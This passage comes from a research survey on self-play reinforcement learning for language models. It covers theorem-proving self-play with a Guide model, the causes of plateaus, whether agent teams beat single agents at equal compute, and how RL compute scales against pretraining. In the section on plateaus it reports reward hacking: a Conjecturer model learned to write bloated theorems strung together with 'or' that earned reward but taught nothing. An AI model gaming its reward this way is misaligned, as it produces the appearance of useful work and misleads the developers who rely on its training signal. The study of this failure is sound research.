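Rewarding a proposer only for difficulty does not train it to write useful problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* by adding a third role. They aimed to solve as many as possible of 3,323 maths problems, which range from school to undergraduate level. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. They had already removed problems that other provers solved easily and tried to remove impossible ones.

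All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover that had already been through large-scale RL. Each round has four steps:

1. For every problem that remains unsolved, the Conjecturer writes a related but easier one.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at every original problem and every new one, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new problem for relevance and clarity.
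4. RL updates the Solver on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it solves more than half the time. It also updates the Conjecturer, but the Guide stays fixed.

The Conjecturer's reward for a new problem is

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the Solver's success rate on the problem. It drops to 0 if the Solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates the problem's relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the problem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. It then calculates

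R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Negative totals count as 0, and so does any problem with a complexity of 3 or 4.

Suppose the Solver proves a new theorem in two of its eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.75. The Guide gives the theorem 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity and finds no unnecessary assumptions, so R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The system then rescales all the rewards in the batch to between 0 and 1. If the theorem's conclusion were a set of loosely related alternatives with a complexity of 3, the reward would be 0, even if the theorem's difficulty were suitable.

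The term "self-guidance" overstates the system's independence. Bailey and colleagues developed the scoring rules by reading the problems from a long trial run and instructing the Guide to give lower scores to problems with the faults they saw. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its scores in the right format only about half the time.

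To compare methods over long runs, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved at least once:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the number of answers the model has generated, which stands in for compute. R_0 is the starting share, C_mid is the amount of compute at which the curve is halfway up, and B sets its steepness. A is the share that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. Self-Guided Self-Play had an A of 67.1%, 7% higher than the best ordinary RL method. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, A typically varied by about 1.1%, so the advantage is probably real.

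They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

- Without the Guide, A was 65.5%. The difference of 1.6 points is only a little larger than the uncertainty in the fit, although the full system was ahead throughout training.
- With a frozen Conjecturer, the system still beat ordinary RL but did worse than the version without a Guide. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that the Conjecturer could write.
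- With neither the Guide nor the link to specific unsolved problems, the system did no better than ordinary RL. The Conjecturer wrote plenty of difficult problems, but they didn't help the Solver with the original list.

Most of the gain therefore seems to come from aiming practice at particular unsolved problems, and less of it from the Guide.

### A small model against a large one

In the paper's headline result, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover. The larger model's score was its pass@4, the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts. For the smaller model, a problem counted as solved if any attempt had ever succeeded. It overtook the larger model after about 200 rounds, when it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem. By then it had also trained on its successes and on practice problems written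 for the ones it couldn't solve.

This result is useful to someone with a list of valuable problems to solve, because it shows that enough practice on those problems can make up for a nearly hundredfold difference in model size. The compute used for this practice works much like inference compute, because it goes toward answering particular questions. The small model was scored on the same problems it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that it became better at mathematics than the larger one. Every run used the 7-billion-parameter model, so the experiment also can't show how the method's benefits change with model size.

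Another result is better evidence that self-play solves problems that ordinary RL doesn't. Ordinary RL left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million generated answers. Self-play made progress on these from the start and solved almost 10% of them, though with 8 million answers.

### Why the gains run out

One cause of plateaus is reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what the designers wanted. Without the Guide, Bailey's Conjecturer learned to write theorems whose conclusions strung together many alternatives with "or". Such theorems eventually made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original problems. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The theorems were difficult enough to earn a reward, but the Solver learned little from them.

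The solver can also stop the process if its answers lose variety, a failure called entropy collapse. When Bailey and colleagues trained the Solver with CISPO, an RL algorithm from the family that most language-model training uses, it soon gave nearly the same answer each time it tried a problem. It then solved each problem either always or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone. Variety stayed stable when the Solver trained only on problems it solved at most half the time.

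A third cause is false diversity. R-Zero penalises questions in the same batch that have similar wording, but a question about chickens and rabbits can need the same algebra as one about cars and wheels. The Challenger can also reuse questions from earlier rounds. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for repeats and found that the share of new questions that matched an old one rose from 71% to 84% during training. The 4-billion-parameter model's maths score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, close to its starting score.

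Their remedy translates each question into a short program that would solve it, then penalises questions whose programs resemble any from earlier rounds. The Solver also practises some old questions again. Repeats fell only from 59% to 53% of questions, and the maths score rose to 52.6 by the fifth round. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1.

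Much of the variety in SPADE's environments comes from outside the model. Before writing an environment, the designer reads a passage from a human-written document, such as a web page or a physics textbook. Without these documents, the designer once wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, and the final average score fell from 58.3 to 53.5. Removing the designer's memory of past environments lowered the score slightly more. Training on a fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, produced an average of only 53.0, which suggests that adapting the environments to the agent matters as well as their quality.

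Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, trace these plateaus to a more general cause: a closed loop eventually has nothing new to teach. They measure this with a small language model trained on the questions and answers from the previous round. If it predicts the new round's text as easily as the old, the new round contains little that is new:

information gain = average prediction error on the new round − average prediction error on the previous round

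They ran six methods for 15 rounds, and in every case performance rose, levelled off and then declined. One of their baselines was R-Diverse, which had improved steadily in Li and colleagues' tests, but those lasted only five rounds. In the most detailed run, which used R-Zero, the information gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 before falling to 28.9% by round 15. The number of different correct solutions per problem had also almost halved, so the model was repeating a narrower set of methods as well as making more mistakes.

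Across the six methods, the information gain fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the best that any stopping time could have achieved. Stopping early preserved the gains but didn't extend them. Adding selected external examples after the stopping point raised the maths average further, from 53.6 to 55.7, as the complement view predicts.

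The measure can't separate useful novelty from noise. A round of gibberish would score highly because it would be hard to predict. Cowsik and colleagues faced the same problem with programs that print random bytes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that novelty isn't enough for choosing external examples, and they also favour examples that resemble the model's past mistakes.

### When no program can check the answer

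All of these loops depend on answers that a program, a set of rules or a vote can settle. Creative writing and scientific speculation have no such check, so the proposer can't reliably measure how hard its tasks are. Yu and colleagues warn that the tasks may swing between trivial and far too hard.

Chu and colleagues used a second model, the Judge, to score the answers, and trained it alongside the Challenger and Solver. Training a judge on its own judgments would only reinforce its biases, so they trained it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer. In others, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task should be better than one written in a single attempt.

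Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions. It preferred the Solver's answer 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. The assembled answers won only 21% of comparisons in the first round, so most of those early training labels were wrong. Their win rate was above 50% from the fourth round on and later reached about 70% to 80%.

The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked in the second. R-Zero also peaked early in the other two teams' experiments, in the third and fourth rounds. On tasks without a single right answer, the model's average rose from 9.6 to 20.8. With a fixed Judge, the model scored similarly for about three rounds, then levelled off and finished at 16.4. Training the Judge therefore seems to have raised the score the model could reach.

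The fixed Judge still provided about 60% of the gain on these tasks and more than 80% on tasks with checkable answers. This Judge was an existing reward model trained on curated preference data, so "zero data" is again only partly accurate. The Judge's share of the gains suggests that a good external judge can matter more than training the judge during self-play, at least over ten rounds.

### AlphaProof and the frontier laboratories

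According to Bailey and colleagues, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof continues its RL training at test time on new problems written by a Gemini model whose parameters stay fixed. Because the Gemini model doesn't learn, this part of AlphaProof is not full self-play. The frozen Conjecturer in their own experiment is a small-scale version of this setup. The Solver in that experiment soon ran out of useful problems, but a much stronger model such as Gemini might keep producing them for far longer.

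At least one large company, Meta, has compared self-play with training on human-made tasks for software repair and found that self-play worked better. The experiment started from a version of Meta's Code World Model before RL. The finished Code World Model learned software repair from human-written or human-curated issues and tests, so its results don't come from self-play.

These publications describe research systems. They don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google used self-play to train their flagship models of 2026, so they give a forecaster no basis for attributing those models' capabilities to self-play.

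## Whether many agents beat one at equal compute

Teams of AI agents often score higher than a single agent, but they usually use several times as much compute. With equal compute, teams of models that have never trained together do better mainly on tasks that split into independent parts, and they do worse on many others. Teams that have trained together keep a small advantage in accuracy and a larger one in speed.

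### Counting the compute

A team might have a planner that sets a sub-goal, an executor that acts and a critic that checks the result. If each makes one model call per step, a 20-step task takes the team 60 calls, while a single agent needs only 20. Comparing their scores directly gives the team three times as much inference compute.

With the same 60 calls, the single agent could make three attempts. Suppose each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, and a test program can recognise a success. At least one of the three attempts then succeeds 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5% of the time. A team that used all 60 calls to reach a 70% success rate would beat one attempt by the single agent but do worse than three.

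Counting tokens measures compute better than counting calls, because a call that reads and writes a lot of text uses more compute than a short one. Time is a separate constraint, and it can matter more than compute. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final Navier–Stokes proof. One agent working at the same speed would need about 27 years to do as much work as that group did in a day.

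### Teams that never trained together

The largest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2026. They tested 260 combinations of benchmark, model and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the prompts, tools and compute budget the same. Besides a single agent, they tried four structures:

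- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents message each other and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents message each other.

The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives average success rates for each benchmark:

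| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% |

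Financial analysis is easier to divide among agents than crafting, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe lookup and an unnecessary inventory check to separate agents, and spent much of its budget on messages about this three-step job. The independent agents did worst on PlanCraft, with a success rate of 17%.

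The single agent's score best predicted whether a team would help. Above a certain score, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. In the journal version, this rule correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of validation cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

The preprint puts the threshold at about 45%. It comes from a fitted formula in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

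0.040 − 0.236P

P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect falls to zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%, but the first coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be noticeably higher or lower. Workbench is an exception, because the decentralised team improved on a single-agent score of 63%. The two validation benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so one task could move a score by five percentage points. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

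The compute match was also loose. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total, but they report that coordination added between 58% and 515% to what a single agent used. Teams therefore seem to have used more compute under the same limit. This makes their losses more convincing than their gains, some of which may come from the extra compute.

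If the threshold is real, each new generation of models will make teams unnecessary on more of today's tasks, as the scaling view predicts. Teams could still help on harder tasks that the new models usually fail. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Kim and Liu (2026) even argued that smarter models increase the need for teams, provided the structure suits the task. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the current frontier, so its results can't establish how today's models would do on projects that take days.

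In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (September 2026), Dylan, Brennan and colleagues tested a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. Every role used the same 7-billion-parameter model with fixed parameters, and an automatic search improved the written instructions for each role. The searches for the team and for a single agent used the same number of model calls. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, the single agent then succeeded 75.4% of the time and the team 76.9%, a difference of two tasks that chance could easily produce (p = 0.80).

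The team and the single agent made equal numbers of calls only during the search. In the final test the team barely won, despite the advantage of making 32.2 calls per task to the single agent's 18.0. On a shopping benchmark the team scored lower, 0.185 against 0.245, though this difference could also be chance. The search produced no useful instructions for the planner or the critic, and their advice rarely changed what the executor did.

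This is good evidence against that team. But 134 tasks are too few to rule out a real advantage of several points, and a 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak to be a useful critic. Stronger models can also fail at teamwork. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

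The models in these experiments had no joint training, which may be why they failed, so the results don't show what agents could do if they learned to work together.

### Telling which agent earned the reward

Training a team with RL raises the problem of credit assignment, which means deciding how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. Suppose a researcher, a writer and a checker produce a report that earns a reward of 1. The researcher found the decisive source, but the checker missed two errors. If all three receive the same reward, RL reinforces the careless checking along with the good research.

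Such mistakes average out over enough attempts, because careless checking makes success less likely. But this can take a lot of data. If careful checking raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, it takes about 400 attempts, half of them with careful checking, before the difference is twice the typical random error. With more agents, more varies between attempts, so each agent's effect is harder to detect.

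### Agent Swarm

Moonshot avoided much of the problem by freezing Agent Swarm's sub-agents. Their answers count as part of the orchestrator's environment, like search results, so the algorithm doesn't have to divide the reward among the agents.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, *Kimi K2.5* reports scores of 60.6% for the model alone and 78.4% for the swarm. A single agent scored 74.9% with context management, which here means discarding old material when its working memory fills up. Context management therefore raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points, 3.5 fewer than the swarm's gain. A swarm also helps with limited memory, because each sub-agent starts with an empty working memory.

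Moonshot did not match total compute. The swarm's budget counts "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the sub-agent that takes the most steps in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and starts three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 20 steps, the count is 21, although the agents take 43 steps in total. Adding a sub-agent to a group raises this count only if it takes more steps than the others. The remaining 3.5 points could therefore come from extra compute.

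The measure does suit Moonshot's other aim, speed. On tasks that required wide searches, the swarm finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score on one such benchmark rose from 72.7 to 79.0.

### Avalon-M1

In November, General Reasoning trained all the agents in a team together. Its model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active per token. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, give them roles and communicate with them on a message board. The copies share parameters, so they differ only in their instructions and what they have read.

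Zarov and colleagues added up the team's rewards and reinforced or discouraged every token from every agent by the same amount, without trying to estimate each agent's contribution. To average out the resulting errors, they used large batches, starting with 200 groups of 16 attempts per update and later using up to 900 groups. A time limit on each attempt made parallel work worthwhile, and a penalty discouraged the chief executive from hiring too few agents.

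The training changed how the teams worked. In software-building tasks, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%, and the share of attempts that included a review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. Teams of eight hires beat the same model working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. Two models without this training each did worse as a team than alone on 12 of the 16, using the same set-up. That supports the idea that teamwork has to be learned, although the other models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar tools.

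Zarov and colleagues then gave a single agent the same number of output tokens as the team by refusing to accept its answer until it had used them. They also ran eight agents that could not communicate and had the same model choose the best answer. Averaging their published scores over the 14 benchmarks on which they ran every method gives:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.2 |
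| Single agent with as many output tokens as the team | 55.9 |
| Eight separate agents and a selector | 55.5 |
| Team with up to eight hires | 56.3 |

The extra tokens explain about nine-tenths of the team's gain. On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, Zarov and colleagues estimate that they explain about four-fifths. The team's advantage was clearest on work that agents could divide, such as professional tasks and web research. On software repair, the team scored 23.5%, while the single agent with equal tokens scored 29.4%.

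The team reached its answers in about a third of the time that the single agent needed with equal tokens, and in a little over half the time of the eight separate agents. These times are calculated and exclude delays from busy servers. On open-ended research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, teams of two and four hires finished slightly ahead of a single agent, but teams of eight finished slightly behind.

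The token comparison shows how best to run this model after training, but leaves open whether training in teams is the best way to produce one. About 90% of the training tokens came from team attempts, so the single-agent baseline is a model that learned mostly in teams. A model trained to work alone with the same RL compute might be a stronger baseline, or a weaker one if teamwork taught skills that also help an agent on its own.

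### MARTI

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, trained small models to debate maths problems. In the main version, two agents each answer, read the other's answer and then answer again. Each agent trains separately, on its own rewards. A program marks every answer, so the agents don't have to share one reward, but it remains unclear whether an agent improved because of its own reasoning or its opponent's. The system adjusts the reward to favour improvement during the debate:

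reward = R + α(R − Q)

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Q is the agent's average score on its earlier answers in the debate, and α sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.5, an agent earns 1.5 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for being right both times, and −0.5 for abandoning a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared a jointly trained debating team with a majority vote over the same number of answers from a single model trained with RL. With Llama-3.2-3B, the vote averaged 30.0% over three maths benchmarks and the debate 32.1%. With Qwen2.5-3B, the vote averaged 40.5% and the debate 45.6%. Before training, debate had scored lower than voting with both models, so joint training reversed the order.

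The result depended heavily on the adjusted reward. Without it, Qwen's debate score fell to 36.6%, below the single model's vote. The comparison also equalized only the number of answers in the final test. During training, each agent in the team had its own server with eight chips, so the debate's advantage may partly reflect more training compute.

### Co-RL

The agents in Agent Swarm, Avalon-M1 and MARTI's debates are usually copies of one model. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, August 2026) trained models from different families together, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Both models answer each question 12 times, and each earns a reward of 1 for every answer that matches the other model's most common one. Training doesn't use the correct answers. The models never work on a task together, so there is no shared reward to divide.

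A model that trains on its own majority vote, as in R-Zero, can reinforce its own mistakes. A second model can correct them, provided that it makes different ones. In a simplified mathematical version with two models, both end up right if

p_A + p_B > 1

where p_A and p_B are their initial chances of answering a question correctly. If A is right 90% of the time and B only 20%, the sum is 1.1 and B learns the correct answer from A. But if A is right 60% of the time and B 30%, the sum is 0.9 and both learn the wrong answer, although A would have learned the right one alone. Mixing models therefore helps only if the corrections outnumber the cases in which a worse partner misleads a better one.

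The corrections did better in the experiments. Yang and colleagues compared each pair with the same two models trained separately on their own votes, so both methods trained two models. In the final test, the jointly and separately trained pairs each gave eight answers per question, four from each model, and the jointly trained pairs scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher. This is the best-matched comparison of joint training among these four systems because it matches both the training budget and the number of answers.

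| System | Baseline | What was equal | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Swarm | One agent with context management | Not total compute | 3.5 points on BrowseComp |
| Avalon-M1 | The same model working alone | Output tokens in the test | 0.4 points on average, in a third of the time |
| MARTI | One model with a majority vote | Number of answers in the test | 2.1 and 5.1 points in maths |
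| Co-RL | The same two models trained separately | Training budget and number of answers | 2.0 to 3.1 points |

### Whether a mixed population adds anything

Co-RL gives some evidence that differences between models are useful in themselves. By the end of training, two models from the same family agreed on 79.8% of questions, and two from different families agreed on 68.4%. Agreement fell to 60.4% when the models came from different families and one of them saw the questions reworded. Across twelve runs, pairs that agreed less tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.88.

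A model could gain more from training with a weaker partner than from training alone. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.9% on seven benchmarks after training on its own votes, 57.4% after training with a smaller Qwen model, and 58.2% after training with Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker than Qwen2.5-7B at the start. The Llama model was also larger than the small Qwen, so the 0.8-point difference between the two partners may not be due only to model family.

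One larger model might be better than any of these pairs. It would make fewer mistakes, although it would tend to repeat the remaining ones when asked the same question several times. The main comparisons in *Co-RL* match two models against the same two models, so they can't show which effect is bigger.

Comparing one large model with several smaller ones is hard because no choice of model sizes equalises both pretraining and inference compute. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size. With the compute needed to pretrain one 70-billion-parameter model, a developer could therefore pretrain four 35-billion-parameter models, each on half as much text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, each small model would have a loss of about 2.02, compared with 1.97 for the large one, so the population's variety would have to make up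 for weaker individual models. Running all four would also take twice as much compute per token as running the large model. To keep inference compute equal, the large model should get two answers for every one from each small model.

A controlled experiment would fix the total budget for pretraining, RL and use, then compare:

1. One large model trained alone, with several answers per question.
2. Four copies of a smaller model trained together.
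3. Four different smaller models trained together.
4. The same four different models trained separately, with their answers combined.

If the mixed population beat the four copies, that would show that variety helps, and if it also beat the models trained separately, that would show that joint training helps. But only a win over the large model would show that a developer should build a population instead of a bigger model. The experiment would need tasks that none of the models had trained on. It would also need to test each small model both alone and in the group, because a group can do well without its members having learned more. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether the gap was growing or shrinking, which matters more to a forecaster than the result at one size.

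A company that already owns several different models has paid for their pretraining, so training them together only has to beat training them separately, as it did in Co-RL. Joint training could therefore become common as a cheap final stage, even if pretraining several models for this purpose would be a poor use of a new budget.

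## What reinforcement learning buys per unit of compute, beside pretraining

Most self-play on language models is a form of RL, so developers who want more of it need more compute for RL. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that scaling RL had taken little compute only because RL started from almost nothing, and that the compute required would soon be prohibitive. Later evidence suggests that Ord's numbers are too pessimistic, but scaling RL still takes much more compute once it uses as much as pretraining.

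### How Ord reached a factor of a million

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* starts with two graphs that OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME, a competition maths exam, against compute on a logarithmic scale that covers a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% as inference compute increases, but only from about 33% to 66% as RL compute increases. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take four tenfold increases in compute (10,000 times as much) instead of two (100 times as much).

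A later graph for o3, the successor to o1, had a similar slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord also compared the finished models and found that o3, with about ten times as much RL as o1, reached the same accuracy with about a third as many tokens, which fits the rule. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on a software benchmark and a science benchmark, but OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 received, so that comparison can't be used to test the rule.

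From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord cites estimates by Jones and Epoch AI that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching one GPT-sized jump would take six, or 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

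This step is the weakest because small errors in the exchange rates grow quickly when compounded. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, where ten times the training replaced fifteen times the search, the 1,000 becomes 225 and the million becomes about 50,000. The Hex agents learned entirely through self-play RL, so the poor exchange rate in OpenAI's graphs can't be a general property of RL.

### Why early RL was cheap

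Suppose that o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining and o3's used 10%. The tenfold increase in RL then raised the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or by about 9%. In return, users could get the same accuracy with a third of the tokens, which is an excellent bargain for a company with millions of users. The bargain gets worse with each further step:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total, with pretraining as 1 | Growth in the total |
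|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | From 1.01 to 1.10 | 1.09-fold |
| From 10% to equal | From 1.10 to 2 | 1.8-fold |
| From equal to 10 times | From 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |
| From 10 to 100 times | From 11 to 101 | 9.2-fold |

xAI may have reached the third row in July 2025. A chart in its launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the model's RL had used about as much compute as its pretraining. Ord estimated that RL compute across the industry had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by hundreds of thousands. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. By Ord's calculation, a GPT-sized jump through RL would mean replacing each of those chips with five data centres of 200,000 chips and using five years of the world's electricity.

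Ord still expected some gains for relatively little compute. The November 2025 revision of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* allows for "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5 from 10 or 100 times as much RL.

### Bits per rollout

Ord offered a reason for the poor returns in an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), on the site of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It compares how many bits of information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

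Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most text is fairly predictable to a model that has already read a lot of it, so each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In RL on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result provides at most one bit. That comes to at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that a rollout might take a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour or two, which would make the difference about three million times.

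Ord qualifies these figures, which are upper limits on what a model could learn. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, and some bits are more useful than others. For example, learning whether a proof worked helps a model more than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

There is also a mathematical objection. A constant inefficiency can't explain the shallow slopes in OpenAI's graphs. Suppose a model's score after training with compute C is

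score = a + b log C

If RL gets only 1/k as much information from each operation, its score is

a + b log(C/k) = (a − b log k) + b log C

RL needs k times as much compute to reach any given score, but the slope, b, hasn't changed, so a tenfold increase in compute still produces the same improvement as before. The slope becomes shallower only if the information per operation keeps falling as training goes on.

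Ord estimates that RL needs six tenfold increases in compute to match two in pretraining, which implies a slope only a third as steep. Longer rollouts could explain part of this gap. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the version released in May 2025. If rollouts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope halves. Another possible cause is that the model gets better at its training tasks, and it learns very little from a success that was nearly certain.

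### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts the argument's point that more inference compute is often the more efficient way to improve when a model can already solve a task some of the time. But the reply advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because the figure comes from slopes read off a few points on graphs whose compute axis has no numbers, and outsiders can't see the details that affect such slopes.

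The missing numbers are the least important limitation, because Ord's November version includes a copy of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range. The data are still thin because the training curves come from one company and one maths exam.

Epoch AI's better objection is that RL methods improve. In one comparison, a newer recipe produced a curve more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI's slope doubled, a tenfold increase in RL compute would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and the factor of a million would fall to 1,000. The comparison used far less compute than OpenAI used for o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope depends on the method. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a small part of training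 costs, and Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks have probably improved returns since then.

The reply also disputes that RL permanently raises what users pay. In an example Ord examined, RL let a model make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. Most of the improvement came from that extra length, which users pay for every time they run the model. But on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

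### What a controlled study found

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) reported the steeper curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 others. To the share of successful attempts, they fitted the same form of S-shaped curve that Bailey and colleagues later used for theorem proving. In this curve, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises towards its ceiling.

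For their best recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2. With that value, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute, from half of C_mid to twice C_mid, and another fourfold increase brings the model to about 98%. In the main comparison of recipes, the ceiling was a success rate of 61%. This curve looks very different from OpenAI's long, shallow line, probably because Khatri and colleagues kept repeating one set of problems. OpenAI may have added new tasks and allowed longer answers as it went along, which would keep raising the ceiling.

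The curve predicted well over the range tested. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second. But that only doubles the compute, and Ord's argument concerns thousandfold or millionfold increases. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found predictions reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, and less consistent in coding and planning. In that study, a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted as well as the S-curve, because the plateau usually appears at more compute than most RL runs can use. A developer may therefore have trouble telling from early results how close the ceiling is.

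Some changes raised the model's performance ceiling, while others only helped it get there sooner. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. The effect of model size is the most relevant to the comparison with pretraining. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. If larger pretrained models get more out of RL, some of the benefit of pretraining appears only in the RL stage. Ord's exchange rates, which treat pretraining and RL separately, leave out this benefit.

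### RL's share of frontier training

Companies rarely publish how much compute their RL uses. Khatri and colleagues report that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) still described spending on RL as generally small beside pretraining. Seven months later, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributed major gains to increases in RL compute and said that laboratories were concentrating on scaling it.

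According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for RL than for pretraining the model it started from. Google DeepMind's report on superintelligence also describes the later stages of training as starting to overtake pretraining. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published a breakdown of training compute for their 2026 flagship models.

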